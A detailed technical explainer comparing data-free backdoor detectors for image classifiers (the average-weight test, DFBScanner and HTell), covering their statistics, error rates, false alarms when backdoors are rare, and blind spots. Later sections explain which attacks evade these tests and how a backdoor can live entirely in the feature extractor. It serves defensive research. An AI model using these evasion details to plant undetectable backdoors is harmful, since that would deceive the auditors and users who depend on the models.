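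New kinds of trigger can explain only part of the drop. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues planted backdoors with eight patches of different sizes, colours and positions in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The average-weight test found 228 of the 360 backdoored networks, or 63 percent, about the same share as in the main retest. Depending on the architecture, it found anywhere from all of them to none. The two experiments used somewhat different sets of architectures, so the similar totals may be partly a coincidence. But the patch results show that the test can fail badly on the simple kind of trigger for which it worked best in 2021.

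Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison in the HTell paper with an additional architecture, SqueezeNet, which ends in a convolution instead of a linear layer. The overall true-positive rate fell to 57.78 percent, and the false-positive rate rose to 15.51 percent. The new set had 150 more backdoored networks than the first, but the number of detections rose by only 11. They also tuned the thresholds on a different set of networks, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

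The test detected some unusual attacks but missed others. It found 43 of 44 networks with an Adaptive-patch backdoor, even though that attack is designed to make the features of triggered pictures resemble those of clean ones, which should weaken the mark in the final layer. It found only 6 of 44 with LOTUS, an attack that divides the pictures into groups and gives each group its own trigger. Yu and colleagues attribute the misses to the more complex feature shifts that several triggers produce. The architectures differed between the two experiments, but the LOTUS networks included ResNet-18, on which the test found nearly all the patch backdoors.

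The test also misses changes that don't raise the average weight. Q leaves out the biases, so it cannot detect the large target bias that Yu and colleagues found in one ResNet-18. In that network and a GoogLeNet with the same kind of trigger, the target class had an ordinary median weight but a higher upper quartile than any other class. In two PreActResNet-18 networks, a long tail of low weights pulled the target's average down, and the test ignores low averages. An auditor who looked at the whole distribution might notice these differences, but averaging removes most of that information.

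The average-weight test has the same weakness against attacks that flip individual bits in a stored network, which often change a few numbers in the final layer and leave the rest alone. It found 24 of 40 such networks and flagged none of the 20 clean ones. Yu and colleagues report that the length of the target class's weight vector was enough to identify the backdoor, but the mean was not. One likely reason is that the mean dilutes a change to a single weight. If a class has 512 weights, raising one of them from 0 to 1 adds only about 0.002 to the average. Length depends on squared weights, so large changes count for more, and positive and negative changes cannot cancel.

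### Who has checked the test

Yu and colleagues designed DFBScanner and HTell as replacements for tests like this one, so they had an interest in showing its limits. However, they retuned its thresholds and published results that favour it, such as those for Adaptive-patch. The two retests share a lead author, a training setup and many attacks, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The report by Reese and colleagues doesn't resolve the question either, because it describes the method without giving error rates, and Fields and other members of the original team helped write it.

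In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) of the University of Houston looked for the signature in backdoored versions of nine pretrained models that analyse computer code. The models detected either vulnerable code or pairs of code that were copies of each other. The researchers plotted the final-layer weights of both classes and found no shift towards higher values in the target class.

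This is a negative result for the underlying signature, but it is weak evidence about the Q test's error rates on images. Both tasks had only two classes, so Q always equaled 1 because the gap between the top two averages was also the full range. Hussain and colleagues therefore had to compare the distributions by eye.

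## DFBScanner: combining 62 statistics of the final layer

The average-weight test computes one number per class, so it misses a backdoor that doesn't change that number. DFBScanner, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, reads the same small part of the model file but computes up to 62 numbers per class, some of which include the bias. It averages them into one score per class and compares the pattern of scores with the usual pattern in clean networks.

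### Twelve statistics for each class

Yu and colleagues start with twelve basic statistics. Some describe the distribution or size of a class's weights, while others involve the bias or compare a class with the other classes. The table gives five of them for class i in a network with n features and C classes, where w_ik is the class's weight for feature k.

| Statistic | Formula | What can make a class stand out |
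|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | μ_i = (1/n) Σ_k w_ik | A general rise or fall in its weights |
| Variance | (1/n) Σ_k (w_ik − μ_i)² | Some weights far from the others |
| Length | ‖w_i‖ = √(Σ_k w_ik²) | Large weights of either sign |
| Sum of weights and bias | b_i + Σ_k w_ik | A raised bias, or a general rise in weights |
| Average cosine distance | (1/C) Σ_j (1 − w_i · w_j / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖)) | A weight vector that points in an unusual direction |

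The sum of weights and bias is the logit that class i would get if every feature equalled 1. The length of the weight vector can show a change that the mean misses. In the earlier example, weights of 2.5 and −2.5 on two otherwise unused features left the target's mean weight at 0, the same as the other classes, but raised the length of its weight vector from 2.4 to 4.3. The other classes' lengths stayed at 2.4.

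Several of the remaining seven statistics duplicate these five. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it ranks the classes identically. "Weight energy" applies softmax to the classes' mean squared weights, which gives the same order as length. DFBScanner computes "weight certainty" by adapting a formula for a network's uncertainty, C / (C + Σ_k w_ik), rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting it from 1. As long as the denominator is positive, a class with a higher mean weight gets a higher certainty. The formula becomes erratic when a class's weights add up to about −C, because the denominator is close to zero. In a ten-class network with 512 features, this happens at a mean weight of about −0.02.

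The other four are the absolute value of the mean, the average absolute weight, the bias alone, and the sum of the mean and the bias, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The twelve statistics rank the classes in about nine different ways.

### Measuring how far a class stands out

Networks differ in the typical size of their weights, so a raw value means little without the other classes for comparison. Yu and colleagues therefore apply four outlier measures to each statistic. If I_i is the value for class i, Ī and σ are the average and standard deviation over all classes, and Q1 and Q3 are the quartiles, the measures are

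z-score: (I_i − Ī) / σ

normalised difference: |I_i − Ī| / (I_max − I_min)

distance above the upper limit: I_i − [Q3 + 1.5 (Q3 − Q1)]

distance below the lower limit: [Q1 − 1.5 (Q3 − Q1)] − I_i

The eight class averages from the previous section (−12, −9, −6, −4, −1, 2, 4 and 20, in thousandths) show how these statistics work. The class at 20, the target, has a z-score of 2.2 and a normalised difference of 0.65, and it lies 3.6 above the upper limit of 16.4. Lowering the smallest average to −30, the change that made the average-weight test miss this class, would reduce the z-score to about 1.75. The upper limit would stay at 16.4, because one extreme value doesn't move the quartiles. A second high class can raise the limit, however. If the class at 4 were at 15, the limit would rise to 23.3 and the target would fall below it.

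The normalised difference and the lower limit also respond to a class whose value is unusually low. This matters for networks like the two PreActResNet-18 models in which a long tail of low weights pulled down the target's average.

Twelve statistics, plus four measures computed from each, give 60 numbers per class. The other two are the sum of the rescaled z-scores of the mean weight and the bias, and the normalised difference of that sum.

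Some of the 62 statistics repeat much of the same information. A z-score only shifts and stretches the original values, and the distance above the upper limit only shifts them, so neither changes the order of the classes. DFBScanner also rescales all its statistics to between 0 and 1 before averaging them. If it does this by setting the lowest class to 0 and the highest to 1, as Yu and colleagues do elsewhere in the method, the original statistic, its z-score and its distance above the upper limit become identical. The distance below the lower limit becomes 1 minus that shared value, so averaging it with any one of the three gives every class 0.5. Some of the 62 statistics would then cancel others, which fits their remark that some indicators can inhibit detection.

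### Choosing which statistics to use

Yu and colleagues tested each statistic alone by counting how often it was highest for the true target class in 780 backdoored networks. The best single statistic identified the target class in 67.3 percent of CIFAR-10 networks, 94.3 percent of traffic-sign networks and 89.3 percent of TinyImageNet networks. Length and weight energy did best in most architectures. The team attributes the weak CIFAR-10 result to the small number of classes, which limits the capacity of the final layer.

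They then used four standard selection methods to find smaller sets of statistics that worked well together. One of these, recursive feature elimination, repeatedly fits a classifier and drops the least useful statistic. Another fits a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. They kept the set with the highest F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the backdoored networks and most of its alarms are right. If sets tied, they chose the smallest.

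They ran the selection once for all networks together, once for each dataset, and once for each pair of dataset and architecture. The table compares the results on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks.

| Numbers used | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 62 | 95.92% | 4.23% | 728 ms |
| One set of 55 for all networks | 96.25% | 2.86% | 720 ms |
| A set for each dataset | 96.83% | 1.90% | 133 ms |
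| A set for each dataset and architecture | 97.17% | 0.95% | 1.06 ms |

Selection added only 15 detections among the 1,200 backdoored networks and cut false alarms from nine to two. Most of the accuracy comes from combining many statistics, since even the full set did far better than the average-weight test on the same networks. Selection improves speed more than accuracy. A scan takes about 1 ms only with the version tailored to each dataset and architecture; with all 62 statistics, a TinyImageNet network took 2.8 seconds.

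### From class scores to a verdict

DFBScanner averages the selected numbers for each class into a score between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues found that flagging a network whenever its highest score passed a single threshold produced many false alarms, because the scores from different attacks were on different scales. The scores of clean networks also vary with architecture and with uneven class sizes.

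The scanner instead compares the suspect's scores with a clean profile, the average scores of clean networks of the same kind. If s_i is the suspect's score for class i and c_i is the clean average, their cosine similarity is

Σ_i s_i c_i / (√(Σ_i s_i²) √(Σ_i c_i²))

The similarity equals 1 when the two lists are proportional and falls as their patterns diverge. DFBScanner flags the network if the similarity is below a threshold λ, and only then names the class with the highest score as the target.

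Suppose a four-class network has a clean profile of (0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4) and λ is 0.95. A suspect with scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3) has a similarity of 0.985 and passes. Another with scores of (0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) has a similarity of 0.88, so the scanner flags it and identifies the third class. The verdict depends on the whole pattern and doesn't require a single class to stand out, so DFBScanner can also flag all-to-all backdoors.

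Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall size of the scores, so it would still be 1 if a backdoor doubled every class's score. The rule for naming the target can also pick the wrong class, because it chooses the highest score instead of the largest rise above the clean profile. If the target normally scores low, the rule can name a class that normally scores high instead.

The clean profile holds one number per class, so it applies only to networks trained on the same classes in the same order. A profile built from ResNet-18s that classify German traffic signs can't be used to check a ResNet-18 that classifies flowers.

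### The benchmark

Yu and colleagues built the main benchmark from the four datasets used in the retest of the average-weight test. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, they combined six architectures with ten attacks and made every class the target in turn. On TinyImageNet, they used four architectures, seven attacks and 40 of the 200 classes as targets. On handwritten digits, they used two small architectures and only the BadNets patch. The main benchmark contains 4,320 networks with all-to-one backdoors and 382 clean ones. The small benchmark is the subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks that they also used for the retest.

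DFBScanner's headline rates of 97.17 percent true positives and 0.95 percent false positives come from the small benchmark. The next table gives results on both benchmarks for the version tailored to dataset and architecture, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Small: backdoored found | Small: clean flagged | Full: backdoored found | Full: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
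| Handwritten digits | 20 of 20 | 0 of 22 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 159 of 180 | 1 of 66 | 541 of 600 | 9 of 126 |
| Traffic signs | 713 of 720 | 0 of 78 | 2,539 of 2,580 | 1 of 150 |
| TinyImageNet | 274 of 280 | 1 of 44 | 1,100 of 1,120 | 6 of 84 |
| All | 97.17% | 0.95% | 97.22% | 4.19% |

The true-positive rate is nearly the same on both benchmarks, but the false-positive rate is more than four times as high on the full one. The headline false-positive rate comes from two false alarms among 210 clean networks, which is compatible with an underlying rate of about 0.1 to 3.4 percent. The full benchmark produced 16 false alarms among 382 clean networks, which is compatible with a rate of about 2.4 to 6.7 percent.

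Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the 210 clean networks are a subset of the 382, the other 172 produced 14 of the 16 false alarms, a rate of 8 percent. A random draw of 210 networks from the 382 would include so few of the false alarms only about once in a thousand times. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The full benchmark has more clean networks, so its 4.19 percent is the better estimate of how often the scanner raises a false alarm.

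DFBScanner's error rates also differ between datasets, which the overall rates don't show. On the full benchmark, it missed 10 percent of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and flagged 7 percent of clean ones. On traffic signs, which again dominate the overall rate, it missed 1.6 percent of backdoored networks and flagged 0.7 percent of clean ones.

The networks behind all the main results were also trained in nearly the same way. Clean and backdoored networks used the same optimiser and learning rate, and 10 percent of the training data for the backdoored ones was poisoned. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives a reason to be cautious about results from such similar training.

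In a 2026 paper on language models, a static weight test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The test's published false-positive rate did not reflect this problem because it was measured only on models trained with the same recipe. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. DFBScanner may be less vulnerable because its outlier measures already cancel out most uniform differences in size, but a different recipe can also change the relations between classes. Yu and colleagues did not vary the learning rate in their experiments.

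### What "data-free" leaves out

Yu and colleagues derived the selected statistics, the clean profile and the threshold from 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks that they trained beforehand. This configuration set is separate from the benchmark and averages about 57 networks for each of the 18 pairs of dataset and architecture. The scan itself is data-free, but training these networks required data.

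The preparation is worthwhile if many auditors scan networks of a common type, because one team can do the work and publish the settings. It helps less with an unfamiliar network. GitHub user EboYu's repository for the method, *DFBScanner*, has separate programs for selecting statistics and for scanning, and its example scan command specifies both the dataset and the architecture. An auditor with a new dataset would have to train a new configuration set, which requires the data that the method was meant to do without.

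In the HTell paper, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that setting a detector's parameters for new architectures can be hard, and that existing methods tend to lose accuracy in open settings with many combinations of architecture and dataset.

Results for other detectors suggest how much accuracy can be lost on architectures a detector hasn't learned from. In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that learn to tell clean networks from backdoored ones using each network's outputs on chosen queries. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On traffic signs, a detector called MNTD scored 0.98 on the simple architecture it had learned from, but between 0.47 and 0.55 on three others. DFBScanner reads weights instead of outputs, so these numbers don't apply to it directly. Yu and colleagues configured the scanner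 for each architecture they tested, so they did not measure how well its settings transfer from one to another.

### Configuring with fewer examples

Yu and colleagues tested how DFBScanner performs with a smaller or less complete configuration set. They trained three alternative sets, ran the scanner on the full benchmark with each, and repeated the procedure three times. Each cell shows the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate, in percent.

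| Backdoored networks in the configuration set | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, two fixed targets | 100 / 0 | 90.16 / 7.14 | 98.41 / 0.67 | 98.21 / 7.14 |
| All attacks, one random target | 100 / 4.55 | 89.83 / 2.38 | 99.15 / 1.33 | 97.86 / 4.76 |
| All attacks, three random targets | 100 / 0 | 91.17 / 4.76 | 99.46 / 2.00 | 98.57 / 3.57 |
| Half the attacks, three random targets | 100 / 4.55 | 88.17 / 3.17 | 98.45 / 1.33 | 96.79 / 4.76 |

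One backdoored network for each combination of attack, architecture and dataset makes 150 in total, and this was enough to match the original set. The preparation could therefore be much cheaper than 864 backdoored networks. (The original set's description doesn't quite add up, since two targets per combination would make only 300.)

Leaving half the attacks out of the configuration set lowered the true-positive rate, weighted by the number of networks, only from about 98.1 percent (with all the attacks and three random targets) to 96.6 percent. The lower figure includes the attacks that remained in the set. If detection of those stayed at 98.1 percent and they made up half the benchmark, the rate for the omitted attacks was about 95 percent. DFBScanner evidently doesn't need an example of each attack, but the omitted attacks produced the same kind of backdoor as the others, in architectures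 and datasets that the configuration set covered.

The team also tested the case of an auditor who downloads a batch of networks, a few of them backdoored, and has no configuration set from which to derive the threshold or the clean profile. For each pair of dataset and architecture, they mixed one, two or three backdoored networks with the 11 to 25 clean ones. They then compared each network's class scores with those of the others and flagged networks whose average similarity was unusually low.

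This approach found all 18 backdoored networks in the first mixture, 35 of 36 in the second and 51 of 54 in the third. It never flagged more than one of the 382 clean networks, whereas the configured scanner flagged 16. One likely reason is that the batch was a good reference, since most of its networks were clean and had the same architecture, classes and training recipe as the suspects. The selected statistics may also still have come from the configuration set, because Yu and colleagues mention only the threshold and the clean profile as missing. An auditor could use this approach for a popular benchmark model with many copies online, but not for a one-off network from a vendor.

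### False alarms when backdoors are rare

About 92 percent of the networks in the full benchmark contain backdoors. DFBScanner raised 4,216 alarms there and 4,200 of them were right, which is 99.6 percent. In a public repository, where nearly all networks are presumably clean, the share would be far lower. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, give the standard formula for the share of alarms that are right, called precision:

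precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the share of networks with a backdoor, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If 1 percent of 10,000 networks contain a backdoor, 100 are backdoored and 9,900 are clean. At the full-benchmark rates, DFBScanner would find about 97 of the 100 but also flag about 415 clean networks, so only 19 percent of its alarms would be right. At the headline rates, it would again find about 97 but flag only 94 clean networks, so 51 percent of its alarms would be right.

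If only ten of the 10,000 networks contained a backdoor, as in the earlier example, precision would drop to about 2 percent at the error rates from the full benchmark.

Huang and colleagues measured the same effect with a detector for economic announcements in share-price data. At least 91 percent of its detections were right when 82 percent or more of the candidates were real announcements, but only 18 percent were right when about 10 percent of the candidates were real. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson had already made the argument about detecting computer intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the field still lacks a clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

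If 1 percent of networks are backdoored and DFBScanner finds 97 percent of them, then by the formula it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent for nine in ten alarms to be right. Showing that a scanner achieves this rate would require testing about 3,000 clean networks without a false alarm, roughly eight times as many as the full benchmark contains.

A scanner with a precision of 19 percent can still be useful as a first filter. In the example, it would reduce 10,000 networks to about 512 and keep 97 of the 100 backdoored ones. Running Neural Cleanse on 512 CIFAR-10 networks would take a little over two days, instead of 44 days for all 10,000. But Neural Cleanse missed more than half the backdoored networks in the small benchmark. If it did no better on the networks that DFBScanner flagged, the two together would miss most of the backdoors.

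Some false alarms may also point to real weaknesses. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, clean networks can develop "natural trojans", which an attacker could exploit, by learning misleading shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. Yu and colleagues did not examine whether the 16 clean networks that DFBScanner flagged had such weaknesses.

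## HTell: testing how the head responds to random features

DFBScanner improves on the average-weight test by extracting more numbers from the same weights. HTell, by Yu and colleagues, also tests the head of the network, but does so by feeding it random numbers in place of a picture's features and checking which classes it favours. An auditor who can run the head this way needs neither its weights nor any pictures.

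### The region that belongs to each class

The head divides the space of possible feature vectors into regions, one for each class, and a vector lies in the region of the class with the highest logit. Yu and colleagues claim that planting a backdoor tends to enlarge or distort the target's region, because the head has to give triggered pictures the target label whatever else they show. Random feature vectors should then land in that region too often, or get unusually high probabilities for the target.

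Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) tested a similar idea earlier, in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*. They fed noise to whole networks and found that the target class acted as a "sink" for it. A clean ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 was more than 95 percent confident about 19 percent of the noise images, while five versions with patch backdoors were that confident about 94 to 100 percent. But they had only one clean network for each pair of dataset and architecture, and they chose the noise level after seeing where the clean and backdoored networks differed most. A clean ResNet-18 was also more sensitive to noise early in training than later, so a poorly trained clean network might look suspicious.

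As evidence for the enlarged region, Yu and colleagues cite *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). That study took flat slices through the space of images, each containing three clean pictures, and recorded the network's label at every point of a grid. In backdoored networks, the areas around the three pictures shrank and the target label filled much of the rest. But the images passed through the whole network, so an extractor that gives most odd images target-like features would produce the same maps even with an ordinary head.

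Yu and colleagues looked at the head directly in GoogLeNets with eight kinds of backdoor. The target class's logit was much higher for random vectors than for clean pictures of other classes, and about as high as for real pictures of the target. GoogLeNet is a favourable case, since the average-weight test also found every patch backdoor in that architecture, so the detection rates across many architectures are better evidence for the claim.

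### From random features to a verdict

HTell first sends 32 images of random noise through the feature extractor to estimate the range of its features. It then generates random vectors, called probes. If the features are never negative, HTell draws each number in a probe uniformly from between 0 and 1. If they take both signs, it draws each number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest value observed. SqueezeNet gets Gaussian probes even though its features are non-negative, because its head applies ReLU and then averages over positions in the picture, which smooths out uniform noise.

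The head then returns a probability for every class and every probe. For N probes h_1 to h_N, HTell computes each class's average probability:

r_i = (1/N) Σ_s p_i(h_s)

It flags the network if the largest r_i exceeds a threshold τ, and it names that class as the target.

The three-class network from earlier illustrates this. After the backdoor was added, its weights were (2, −1, −1, 0) for A, (−1, 2, −1, 0) for B and (−1, −1, 2, 5) for T. The table shows four non-negative probes. The last column gives T's probability when its fourth weight is reset to 0.

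| Probe | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of T | Probability of T | Without the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| (0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6) | 1.1 | −0.4 | 2.3 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7) | −0.9 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.8, 0.4) | −0.3 | −0.9 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

T's average probability is 0.67 with the backdoor and 0.28 without it. At a threshold of 0.5, HTell would flag the network and identify T as the target. The second and third probes look more like A and B pictures than like T pictures, but a moderate fourth feature is enough to make the head classify them as T. Four probes are too few for a real test, since A averages 0.45 in the clean version by chance. Over all possible uniform probes, T has the highest logit 85 percent of the time with the backdoor, compared with a third of the time for each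 class without it.

For PreActResNet-18, HTell replaces the average with the square root of the summed squared probabilities, which gives more weight to a few confident responses. If one class gets a probability of 0.2 on each of 100 probes and another gets 1.0 on 20 of them and 0 on the rest, both average 0.2, but the new measure is 2.0 for the first class and 4.5 for the second. This suits a head that gives the target class a high probability only for features in certain directions.

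### Detection rates

Yu and colleagues tested HTell on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks. The benchmark resembles the one used for DFBScanner, with SqueezeNet added. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Backdoored networks found | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 682 of 700 | 4 of 147 |
| Traffic signs | 2,988 of 3,010 | 3 of 175 |
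| TinyImageNet | 1,113 of 1,120 | 2 of 84 |
| All | 99.03% | 2.11% |

HTell's clearest gain over DFBScanner is on CIFAR-10, where it missed 2.6 percent of the backdoored networks and DFBScanner missed 10 percent. HTell's overall false-positive rate was 2.1 percent, half of DFBScanner's 4.19 percent, but this comes from nine false alarms among 426 networks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 percent. At the measured rates, if 1 percent of networks contained a backdoor, about a third of HTell's alarms would be correct, compared with a fifth of DFBScanner's.

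An HTell test takes an average of 12.69 milliseconds on a graphics card. On a smaller set of networks, it took 14 milliseconds on a desktop processor and 83 on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. DFBScanner is faster, at one millisecond, but the difference matters little in practice to someone screening a repository.

### Uniform or Gaussian probes

Using the wrong kind of probe hurts detection much more than any of these differences. Yu and colleagues tested both kinds on four architectures. Each cell gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate, in percent.

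| Architecture | Sign of features | Uniform probes | Gaussian probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Never negative | 99.1 / 1.1 | 81.3 / 8.2 |
| VGG-16 | Never negative | 98.7 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 12.5 |
| EfficientNet | Both | 62.5 / 10.0 | 96.8 / 0.0 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Both | 57.1 / 9.1 | 98.1 / 1.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the probes have to match the features the head normally receives. For a head with a single linear layer, one can also work out which properties of the weights each kind of probe picks up. Over many uniform probes, the logit of class i averages

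b_i + n μ_i / 2

where n is the number of features and μ_i is the class's mean weight. It scatters around this average with a standard deviation of ‖w_i‖/√12. Over Gaussian probes with standard deviation σ, the average is only b_i and the scatter is σ‖w_i‖. Uniform probes therefore react strongly to a raised mean weight, which is what the average-weight test looks for. Gaussian probes ignore the mean and react to the bias and the length of the weight vector.

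In the three-class example, Gaussian probes would give T the highest logit 40 percent of the time instead of 85 percent, because a negative fourth feature counts against T as often as a positive one counts for it. This fits the drop for ResNet-18. It also fits PreActResNet-18, where the average-weight test found none of 72 patch backdoors. If mean weights are a poor sign of the backdoor there, probes that mostly measure mean weights should do badly.

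VGG-16 fits less well. In VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average-weight test found one of 32 patch backdoors, while HTell found all 32 with uniform probes. The biases may explain some of this difference. Another possible reason is that HTell treats the whole last block as the head, which can include several layers, while the average-weight test reads only the last layer. Yu and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

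### When weights and responses disagree

The two kinds of test can disagree even when the relevant information is the same. In the earlier eight-class example, the target had a mean weight of 20 thousandths and the next class had 4. With 512 features and uniform probes, their average logits are about 5.1 and 1.0, and the target's probability is 0.97, ignoring the scatter and the biases. Lowering the smallest mean to −30 thousandths made the average-weight test miss the target, but it leaves this probability at 0.97 because softmax already assigned the lowest class almost no probability. Raising the second-highest mean to 15 thousandths also made that test miss the target, but the target's probability would still be 0.77.

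Yu and colleagues found that the two tests gave very different results in trained networks too. The average-weight test detected 6 of 44 LOTUS backdoors, and HTell detected 43. They also tried DFBA, the attack that can edit a backdoor into a finished network within milliseconds. Both tests detected it in all 32 ResNet-18 networks, but in the 32 VGG-16 networks the average-weight test detected it in only one and HTell in all of them.

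A weight statistic can also reveal a change that barely affects the responses. In the earlier example with weights of 2.5 and −2.5 on two unused features, DFBScanner's length statistic would clearly pick out the target. But the two weights tend to cancel on a random vector, which rarely pushes both features in the right direction at once, as the trigger reliably does. The target would therefore have the highest logit on only about 37 percent of probes, whether uniform or Gaussian, compared with 33 percent without the backdoor.

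HTell also reduces the responses to one number per class, and its accuracy depends on how that number is calculated. If Yu and colleagues used the average probability for every architecture, HTell would wrongly flag 10.9 percent of clean CIFAR-10 networks. With the square-root measure, it would wrongly flag 3.4 percent and find nearly as many backdoors. Either measure would find about 97 percent of the backdoored networks, compared with 89 percent if HTell counted how often each class comes first.

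In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten backdoor attacks by the changes each left in the images, the features and the parameters. No family of attacks had small effects in all three. The parameter results also varied with the statistic used. DFBA stood out on two measures of individual channels but much less on a third, which used a different layer and combined the values differently. The team did not test HTell or final-layer scans, but its results are another reason not to clear a network based on one number.

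Like a scan of the weights, HTell can't distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one if their heads are identical, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can easily exploit this. All-to-all and clean-label backdoors may not produce a single peak, so for these the researchers compare the whole pattern of responses with a clean profile, as DFBScanner does with its scores.

### Thresholds and outside evidence

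Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the probes, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. They set each threshold to catch as many backdoors as possible while keeping false positives below 5 percent. The threshold also varies with the task. For classifiers built on backdoored extractors, it was 0.179 for house numbers (ten classes) and 0.081 for traffic signs (43 classes).

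HTell may be more sensitive than DFBScanner to how a clean network was trained, because scaling all the weights equally changes the softmax probabilities. In the eight-class example without the target, the highest probability among the seven remaining classes would be 0.47, again ignoring scatter and biases. Doubling every weight would raise it to 0.68 without any backdoor. Yu and colleagues trained their networks with one default recipe, so their false-positive rate may not hold for networks trained differently.

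A test's margin for error can shrink when it is used on a different model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the lowest-scoring working backdoor scored 2.2 times the weight test's threshold on the language model used to develop the test, but only 1.34 times the threshold on another, where the threshold was based on a single clean model.

An auditor with many similar networks can rank them by HTell score instead of setting a fixed threshold. Yu and colleagues tested this by mixing 10 backdoored networks with 100 clean ones. On CIFAR-10, they tried four architectures, not including PreActResNet-18 or VGG-16, and average precision ranged from 91 to 100 percent. An average precision of 100 percent means that every backdoored network ranked above every clean one.

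Six of HTell's seven authors also wrote the DFBScanner paper, and no outside group appears to have published a test of HTell. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest independent evidence. It studied networks that find and label several objects in a picture. The team collected each network's raw candidate detections on clean images and compared the mix of classes in them with the class frequencies in the network's training data. They treated a large difference as a sign of a backdoor, which classified 288 networks with 97 percent accuracy, although they chose the cut-offs on those same networks.

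This supports the idea that a backdoor can change which classes a network tends to predict even without a trigger. But Wang and colleagues used real images and ran the whole network, and they warn that uneven class sizes can also shift the predictions. HTell lacks the class frequencies needed to correct for this. It flagged only three of 175 clean traffic-sign networks, even though their classes differ about tenfold in size. If its thresholds came from networks trained on the same uneven data, though, they would already allow for the imbalance.

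## How the feature extractor can carry a backdoor alone

The average-weight test, DFBScanner and HTell all look for the backdoor in the network's final layer. Skeptics of this approach start from the same margin condition as its supporters. The condition constrains the products of weights and features, so the right change in the features can satisfy it while every weight and bias in the final layer stays the same.

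### A shift towards the target class

The three-class network from earlier can demonstrate this. Its clean class weight vectors are (2, −1, −1, 0) for A, (−1, 2, −1, 0) for B and (−1, −1, 2, 0) for T, with no biases. The table gives the logits for a clean A picture and for the same picture after four feature shifts, using the same weights in every row.

| Feature shift | Resulting features | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of T |
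|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | −3 | −3 |
| (0, 0, 4, 0) | (3, 0, 4, 0) | 2 | −7 | 5 |
| (−3, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) | −3 | −3 | 6 |
| (0, 0, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 0, 2) | 6 | −3 | −3 |
| (0, 0, 0, 200) | (3, 0, 0, 200) | 6 | −3 | −3 |

In the second row, the trigger adds 4 to the third feature, the one that real T pictures use. T now scores 3 higher than A. The gap was 9, and each unit of shift closes it by 3, so any shift above 3 is enough. The same shift makes the network classify B pictures as T, because the weights for A and B are symmetric. Every class still has a mean weight of 0 and a weight vector of length 2.4. All 62 of DFBScanner's statistics would match the clean network's, and HTell's probes would get the same responses.

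In the third row, the trigger also removes A's own feature, so the final layer receives exactly what a real T picture would produce, as in the earlier example of the disguised stop sign.

The last two rows use the fourth feature, whose weights are all zero, so even a shift of 200 has no effect until the final layer changes. Yu and colleagues have this case in mind when they argue in the HTell paper that δ tends to be at right angles to clean features. The two sides agree on the algebra but disagree about the direction of δ.

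The change in the weights can be tiny even along an unused feature. In a proof about linear classifiers, Flynn and colleagues take a clean weight vector and add a component in the trigger's direction, with a size inversely proportional to the square root of the trigger's strength. If the strength quadruples, this component halves, but its contribution to the score doubles. As the trigger gets stronger, the weight vector approaches the clean one while the average lead on triggered inputs grows without limit. The weights never become exactly clean, but no fixed threshold on the size of the change would catch every such backdoor.

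The argument for an unchanged final layer extends to networks of any size. A clean final layer labels at least some real T pictures as T. An extractor could compute the usual features for every picture without the trigger, and output the features of one of those T pictures whenever the trigger is present. With the clean final layer on top, this network would have perfect attack success and unchanged clean accuracy, so a backdoor doesn't need to leave a mark in that layer. A real extractor, with limited size and ordinary training, may or may not get close to this ideal.

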